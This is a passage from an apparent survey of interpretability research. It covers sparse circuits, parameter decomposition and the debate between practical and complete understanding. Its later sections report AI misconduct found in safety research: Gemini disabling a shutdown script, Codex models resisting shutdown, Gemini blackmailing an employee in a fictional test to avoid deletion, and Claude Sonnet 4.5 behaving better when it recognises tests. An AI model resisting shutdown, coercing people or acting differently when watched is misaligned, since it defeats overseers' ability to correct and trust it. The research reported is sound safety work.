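$$\sum_j \frac{e^{q d_j}}{\sum_k e^{q d_k}}\; s_j$$

To check that the query is constant, the team fixed it at one value on all kinds of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the output.

This is the cleanest of the three circuits the researchers worked through by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The edge counts in the table include every edge between a circuit's parts and the rest of the model, because a part with few edges is easier to trace and has fewer ways to serve other functions.

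| Task | Parts in the circuit | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Close a flat or a nested list | 6 channels | 283 |

The count for the list task excludes another 59 channels and neurons, with 1,217 edges, that the team did not describe. The team thinks someone could find the string circuit just by following edges, without any prompts for the task, but doubts this for the other two circuits.

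The list circuit led to a successful prediction. To decide between `]` and `]]`, one head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over a hundred. The model should therefore close long nested lists with `]` instead of `]]`, and it does, even without pruning. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list cause the opposite error. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also made errors on the long lists, which suggests that they detect nesting in a similar way.

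### Smaller circuits and what they cost

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss.

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, because the nonzero weights can go in more places and there are fewer of them per neuron. By contrast, longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

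The team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of those weights are set to zero, leaving at least about 42 million nonzero, so the models are far less sparse than if 999 in 1,000 were zero.

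Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Better software would narrow the gap, but the team argues that even purpose-built hardware couldn't close it, and expects that nobody will train a frontier model this way.

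### How much simpler than name completion?

Leo Gao, who led the project, has described the new circuits as orders of magnitude simpler than the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. About half a dozen channels and neurons explain a behaviour that he considers roughly as complex. The older circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels before counting queries, keys and values separately.

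The raw counts support him, but they exaggerate the effect of sparse training. Wang and colleagues never tried to remove unneeded channels from inside their heads, and they kept the backup heads for completeness, while a search for the smallest circuit would drop both. Closing a string may also be an easier task, since the model only has to reproduce whichever of two quotation marks came earlier. In one respect the counts understate the difference, because the string circuit includes the MLP neurons it uses and the older circuit includes none. The sixteenfold reduction better estimates the effect of training because that comparison matched the tasks, the pruning method and the models' overall ability.

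Gao acknowledges the comparison is harder because his team built new models to be interpretable, although he expects the methods to extend to existing ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls having to train new models a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

### A stricter ablation, and how circuits still pass it unfairly

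Wang and colleagues took their replacement averages from prompts similar to the task's, while Gao and colleagues averaged over the whole training text. Gao's replacement values therefore contain almost no task-specific information, so the circuit has to supply it. In the reverse test, removing only the circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance.

Causal scrubbing would be stricter in two ways. It requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text, not only its average, which the team found much harder to satisfy in early tests. It also requires that values the explanation treats as equivalent are interchangeable. For example, if a neuron only signals that a string is open, how strongly it activates shouldn't matter. The team tried reducing every node in a circuit to two values. This worked for some tasks and failed for others, partly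 because some nodes have more than two meaningful levels, such as outside a list, inside one, and inside a nested one.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that the pruning can produce circuits that the original model doesn't use. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Four results then cast doubt on those circuits:

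- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" must follow a sentence about a man and "when" one about a woman. It was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes. Choosing "he" or "she" took about 10.
- In the original model, a head attends strongly to the person's name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attends to every token equally, and gets away with it because the remaining value channels respond only to names.
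- Some nodes changed their meaning. One responds to male names in the original model and to female names, with the opposite sign, after pruning.
- Circuits failed on new prompts where the model succeeded.

The last result comes from a simplified version of name completion. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should continue with "him", for Leo. Drori pruned on prompts with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The original model can't rely on that shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used the shortcut and almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

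Drori set the deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages did, but concedes that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, a circuit would have needed around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The results are evidence against the pruning method, as Drori says, but they do not show whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

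*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for each of 16 story prompts. On average, the circuits reproduced the probability of the model's answer almost exactly, and removing them typically left about 12% of that probability. For some prompts, much of the probability survived the removal, which suggests that the model has redundant routes to the answer. High scores on these usual tests can't show whether a neuron changes its role once the other neurons are removed.

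### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid the pruning problem is not to prune. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, take a single weight from an MLP, set it to zero, and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech". To test a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If $CE_0$ is the normal loss, $CE_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $CE_f$ the loss in this test, the rule recovers

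$$1-\frac{CE_f-CE_0}{CE_\varnothing-CE_0}$$

of the weight's effect. A good rule must recover at least 75%, its negation must recover at most 25%, and it may hold at no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that succeed by covering everything.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
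| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights, so sparse training does make individual weights more interpretable, and this result doesn't depend on choosing a task or circuit. Among the weights that affect the loss most, about a quarter pass in the sparse models. But most weights still have no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

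### Bridges to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with a bridge before every attention and MLP sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. The training rewards accurate conversion. It also includes hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and rewards predictions that match those of the dense model alone.

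In the experiment, the researchers choose a readable channel in the sparse model and calculate how much its value would change on a contrasting prompt. If $a_t$ is the channel's value at token $t$, $a'_t$ its value on the contrasting prompt and $g$ the decoder's vector for that channel, they add

$$\lambda\,(a'_t-a_t)\,g$$

to the dense model's activation, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When they did this with the channel for the type of quotation mark, on a prompt with a double mark, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single one. A channel for lines that should end in a colon had a similar but weaker effect after `return True`, which a new line should follow.

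These two hand-picked cases show that researchers can use a readable channel in one model to find a direction that controls the other, but not that the dense model computes that direction with the same circuit. The team calls the work preliminary. Because a sparse copy of a frontier model would be too expensive, they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow, important set of prompts, such as those involving deception.

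### Splitting an ordinary model's weights into simpler pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and leaves its behaviour alone. It assumes that the weights are a sum of simple mechanisms, only a few of which matter for any one token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present the most developed version, from the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as

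$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

where each piece reads one direction of the incoming vector, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

An auxiliary network estimates the importance $g_c$ of every piece at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training multiplies each piece by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's predictions to stay the same. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces low.

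The choice of factors matters because two pieces can cancel out. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a simple ablation would make both look irrelevant, even though removing only one would change the score. An earlier version of the method chose the factors at random. The new version also uses an adversary, which searches by gradient ascent for the factors that do the most damage.

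The team applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these had any effect, and an average of 205 matter at a given token. To judge faithfulness, they measured the loss with different sets of pieces and found the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
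|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces therefore add up to nearly the whole model, but the few that the method selects for each token reproduce a much weaker one. The adversary does more damage, raising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions to 0.83 after 20 steps of search and to 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but they have no exact standard for how much is enough.

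The method avoids one problem of Anthropic's transcoders, which split general features into ever narrower ones as the dictionary grows. It didn't use more pieces when allowed up to four times as many. It also needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

The team tested control on emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal only with them. They changed one piece's output so that the model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of a small add-on with 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects.

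### Attention that spans several heads

Anthropic's attribution graphs took attention patterns as given. Parameter decomposition splits the attention matrices in the same way as the others, and the pieces can extend over all the heads in a layer. A head's attention score comes from its query and key matrices, so it becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$W_{QK}^h=\sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\top}U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,V_{K,c'}^\top$$

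The number in brackets is how strongly query piece $c$ and key piece $c'$ interact in head $h$. (The model also rotates queries and keys according to their distance apart, which lets the interaction depend on distance.)

In the second layer of the model, one head looks like a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The decomposition attributes this to one query piece and one key piece, both active at nearly every token. The same two pieces produce this behaviour in several neighbouring heads, and removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. The query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text in most heads. The label "previous-token head" therefore fits poorly, because several heads share the behaviour and this head also does other things.

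### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced single predictions from input to output. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. With ordinary pruning, six pieces were enough to produce this prediction. One route through them carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and another uses the verb to predict a pronoun. The six pieces raised the probability to 0.90, higher than the full model's, which suggests that something is missing. When the adversary could switch the other pieces partly or fully back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. Pruning against the adversary gave a graph of 150 pieces, which kept the probability at 0.44. The original six are the core of the mechanism, and many of the others seem to make competing words less likely. The team doesn't claim to understand the full graph.

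They believe that the same flaw affects much of the research on circuits, and a comment from researchers in this area beneath Drori's post proposes using an adversary to fix the faults found there. Their second example shows why this matters for the string circuit. To close an angle bracket in `< u , v >`, the ordinary model needed 14 pieces under simple pruning and 158 under adversarial pruning. The sparse model's 12-node circuit for closing a quotation mark was found with simple pruning. The units and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but if the sparse circuit stayed small under adversarial pruning, that would be much stronger evidence that training had simplified the computation itself.

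## The dispute over complete and practical understanding

The team behind parameter decomposition needed more than ten times as many pieces of a model to explain one closing bracket under a strict test as under a lenient one. Whether the extra pieces are worth explaining depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to change the bracket may be able to ignore them, but someone who wants to rule out every hidden influence on it has to account for them. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind publicly disagreed with researchers at OpenAI about whether the field should aim for complete or practical understanding.

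### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and worked on the studies of modular addition and athletes' sports. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer whole models. He thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help, if other techniques filled the gaps. That December, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had changed direction.

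The team's main aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon. It gives two reasons for the change. Models now behave in ways that matter for safety, so researchers can study such behaviour directly, and progress towards full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. The obstacles it lists are superposition, self-repair, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and the long reasoning and tool use of newer models. It also sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use as frontier models.

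A project now starts from a goal for future systems, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Nobody can experiment on future systems, so the researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. Here, they might try to suppress the difference in a current model that behaves differently in tests. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. But it can also mislead them. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

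Researchers on the team may also follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. They then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or extend the period. The team advises against extending it more than once.

The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing (training a simple classifier on the activations) and steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the behaviour). In one investigation, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it of a shutdown before the last one. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. From its written reasoning, it seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the shutdown happen. When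 the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining any activations. This explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### What the team's examples support

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the vector as simply the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Sparse autoencoders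 did no better, despite years of work on them.

This is good evidence that a simple method can be useful without a full explanation, but weaker evidence for starting from a proxy task. By Google DeepMind's own account, Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The team uses objective tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. In a related project on the model's assistant persona, researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal. Google DeepMind attributes these successes to good research taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

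The 8% figure may also be confounded. The vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. Checking would require knowing more about what the vector does inside the model.

Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports proxy tasks more directly. The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to reduce their reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but it couldn't say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built on a few sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Nanda says the autoencoders did worse than linear probes and steering vectors at detecting or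 changing a concept that researchers already have in mind. They did better at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious programme a few days after the announcement, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compares current practice to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields little information, and the programmer may never notice a wrong assumption. A debugger, by contrast, shows what the program is doing at every step. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when several hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming (hiding aims that its developers would reject).

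Modular addition gives this argument some support. The Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly, so researchers had to look inside them to tell them apart. However, a network's variables have no names, unlike the programmer-named variables that a debugger displays. Two teams that could see every weight of a small network still disagreed about how it combined permutations. Full access therefore helps only if researchers can reliably interpret what they see.

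Gao's second argument is that understanding should last longer than a fix that works for unknown reasons. He likens such fixes to changing settings in broken software until it runs. A researcher who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, which would make this advantage more important. Google DeepMind thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. Much of the dispute comes from this disagreement, which no experiment on current models can settle.

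Detailed explanations don't necessarily transfer well, either. In the Pythia models, the same classes of heads completed names across model sizes and stages of training, but the individual heads changed. Gao hopes that small models contain recurring patterns that would make larger ones easier to analyse. A fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, could then help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

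He also argues that the programme has good ways to measure progress. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, pick out two of his measures: whether features and their written descriptions are faithful and let someone predict the features' activity, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour in causal tests. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to begin with weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. He wants the field to give more credit for tightening tests, because a result that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an older one.

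A score of zero leaves room for improvement, but researchers would also score zero if the goal were impossible. Progress on weaker tests can mislead too. For example, some of the circuits that Drori pruned from sparse models passed the usual test by using a shortcut that the original model didn't rely on. Gao accepts that researchers will find flaws in each measure and have to replace it, as they do in other fields.

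### How much a person can understand

A commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean. The commenter thinks it is unattainable if it means that one person can answer any question about a model, because models absorb much of the detail of the world and nobody can know all of it.

A weaker goal is for the person to look up the relevant details for each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that no structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowledge of the whole model. The remaining option is to give up certainty and seek answers that are more robust than behavioural tests can provide. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this option, but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads make it difficult in practice. They also asked why anyone who had settled for this should still call the programme ambitious.

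The step about hidden structure is hard to answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup heads matter only after the name mover heads are turned off. But it doesn't follow that the two programmes are the same. A researcher who gives up certainty can still try to explain every part that affects a behaviour, while a pragmatic researcher can stop as soon as an intervention works.

Another commenter accepted that existing methods are very limited but objected to judging them by what they can do now. This commenter considered a method promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. This is a reasonable standard for basic research, but it makes failure hard to recognise. Gao's tests could help if researchers said in advance what scores they expected after two or five years.

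A mathematician raised a different possibility, that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of a model's inputs but no single explanation that covers all inputs. The separate circuits for ABBA and BABA sentences are a mild example. If this is common, complete understanding might consist of a very large collection of local explanations, and researchers would need a way to tell which one applied to a given input.

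### Can anyone compress a large model into an explanation?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had objected to the ambitious programme earlier, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph-length explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the weights. They suggest that if such an explanation existed, the model itself could probably be much simpler. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related position, that faithful explanations grow with the system until they become useless.

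This is a good argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but most researchers explain one behaviour at a time. A short explanation also doesn't have to replace the model. The layer-level account of retrieval correctly predicts what models of very different sizes do when researchers paste a request into another story, although nobody could use it to answer questions about a story. Circuits don't always grow with ability either. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, bigger and sparser models were both more capable and simpler to explain.

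How briefly researchers can explain a model's behaviour probably depends on the behaviour. They could reduce modular addition to a short formula because it follows a rule. They found no short description of how Pythia-2.8b looks up athletes' sports, and there may not be one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing when they argue that a compressed explanation is likely to omit rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles inputs that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those inputs. Name completion fits this argument well, because the 26-head circuit reproduced few of the full model's errors.

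They also argue from the field's record, describing its returns as "roughly nonexistent". One example is the study of Chinchilla, which took months and produced an explanation that worked less well when the labels changed. Their article appeared in May 2025, before the work on steering Sonnet 4.5 and on sparse circuits. The steering result wouldn't necessarily change their minds, since it came from a method close to the one they recommend.

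### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down, starting with a property of the whole model, such as honesty. Their preferred method is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. In a simple version, researchers record the activations at one layer for a prompt that shows the property, $h^+$, and for one that doesn't, $h^-$. They then change the activations $h$ on a new prompt:

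$$v = h^+ - h^-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also measure how far $h$ extends along $v$ to estimate how strongly the property is present. They usually average over many pairs of prompts, although one pair was enough for Sonnet 4.5. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using representation engineering to make models more honest and harder to attack, to remove knowledge that people could misuse, and to edit a model's values.

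Representation engineering and Anthropic's attribution graphs use the same kind of unit, since a feature is also a direction in activation space. But an attribution graph traces how features affect one another, while a representation engineer chooses a property in advance and doesn't need to know how the model computes it.

The objection about rare cases also applies to this method. A direction taken from contrasting prompts captures what those prompts have in common, so it may miss an unusual form of dishonesty. Successful control also doesn't show how the model normally produces the property. Researchers met the same problem with factual editing, where a successful edit in one layer didn't show that the model had stored the fact there.

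Detailed analysis can also improve top-down control. Todd and colleagues built a function vector from ten heads in GPT-J. When the prompt contained no examples, this vector raised the model's accuracy far more than an average of the whole layer did.

### Do practical tests crowd out understanding?

Some critics of Google DeepMind's approach worry that it would discourage open-ended research. One commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that asking for a route to impact steers people away from major discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller practical steps. Historical examples can't settle this, because people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded and forget most of the others.

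David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, gives three purposes for interpretability: detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and answering scientific questions about what thinking is. He considers the second the most important but mainly defends the third. His example is Galileo, who pointed his improved telescope at the sky despite its obvious military uses. Bau counts research on fact editing, function vectors and filter heads as part of this scientific work. A reader objected that Galileo was already trying to answer a major question of his time, whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. His position is therefore closer to Google DeepMind's than it first appears, since both want curiosity to have some direction.

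A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes a more specific objection. It distinguishes judging a method by what it teaches researchers about a model from judging it by whether it improves a practical result. Methods that work with activations take extra effort, and when judged by practical results, they compete with prompting and other methods that don't require that effort. The post predicts that, over time, only work that outperforms these alternatives will continue, whether or not it explains anything.

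The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate activations into text. Anthropic warned that it could describe things that aren't in the activations, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. The post concludes that the method offers no mechanistic understanding and may also be unreliable for safety. But the warning concerns what could happen in principle, and a monitor that sometimes makes mistakes may still be useful if researchers know its error rate.

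Recent evidence supports the claim that simple methods are hard to beat. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether tools that read activations help predict how changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. On 4,433 claims about Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, the tools did not improve predictions over reading the transcript alone. By Google DeepMind's standards, this is a reason to read the transcript first. But such results could also end work that might have explained the behaviour later, which is the concern raised in the blog post.

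Google DeepMind had already partly answered this objection, because a proxy task can test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. The Google DeepMind team calls this an imperfect test, because the investigators could search the training data and find some obviously suspicious documents. For other projects, the proxy task can be to predict what an intervention will do. This allows for basic research if the prediction can concern any behaviour, but allows less of it if the prediction must also concern safety.

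### What the Google DeepMind team did next

The team's choice of unit had changed considerably by 2026. In the first of a series of updates, Google DeepMind studied why Gemini sometimes behaves unethically in artificial tests. In one test, Gemini plays an AI system at a fictional company and can prevent its deletion only by blackmailing an employee. The researchers used another language model to classify Gemini's written reasoning, and explained the behaviour without referring to layers, heads or features.

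When Gemini clearly recognised that a situation was artificial, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It behaved better when it thought the situation was a safety test or a trap, and worse when it thought the situation was a puzzle or a simulation. The researchers point out that this correlation doesn't prove that Gemini's interpretation caused its actions.

The result complicates the proxy task of suppressing test awareness. Steering away this awareness may reveal bad behaviour in a model that behaves perfectly in a test. But if a model behaves badly because it thinks it is solving a puzzle, the same steering might improve its behaviour, which would be only weak evidence that the model is safe. The team had advised researchers to keep checking whether a proxy task still tracks the real goal, and here it found a case where the task tracks that goal less closely.

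In later updates, Josh Engels and colleagues on the team report that very simple AI agents can reliably find differences in behaviour between models. They also trace many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training on example responses, and try filtering those examples. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the name-completion study, now describes his work as post-training to better align Gemini, though one of his 2026 papers is about how models compute the confidence they express.

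Others continued the ambitious programme, for example by decomposing the weights of ordinary models. Barez and colleagues think models designed to be interpretable partly bridge the two programmes, because building them uses practical engineering to pursue full understanding. But they are unsure whether this approach can ever achieve that understanding.

### What each position implies for the choice of behaviour and unit

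| Position | Behaviours to study | Parts to name | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Safety-relevant behaviour in current large models | Any, or none if prompts are enough | Progress on a proxy task |
| Complete | Behaviours simple enough to explain fully, then harder ones | Small ones, such as neurons, channels or weights | Passing stricter tests of faithfulness |
| Top-down | Broad properties such as honesty | Directions across many neurons | Reliable control of the property |

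Wang and colleagues chose name completion because they expected to be able to explain it. Google DeepMind would first choose an important behaviour and then look for a method. It doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 small good defaults for exploration, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models, and it asks anyone who studies them for a stronger justification. That requirement would apply to several of the most detailed explanations in the field. From Gao's point of view, small models are the sensible place to start, since researchers can't yet explain even those completely.

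The positions differ less on what the field as a whole should do. Google DeepMind calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. The commenter who thought full understanding was impossible also wants most of the ambitious projects to continue. Barez and colleagues say no research programme is best for every purpose. Hendrycks and Hiscott would allow some mechanistic work but give it fewer resources.

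The practical question is therefore how to divide people and money. Google DeepMind argues that the next researcher to join the field should probably choose practical work, because too few people do it. But the team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Many people do curiosity-driven research on model internals, but far fewer may be trying to explain a whole model. Counting the researchers who work on each would help answer this question more than another example of a successful method.
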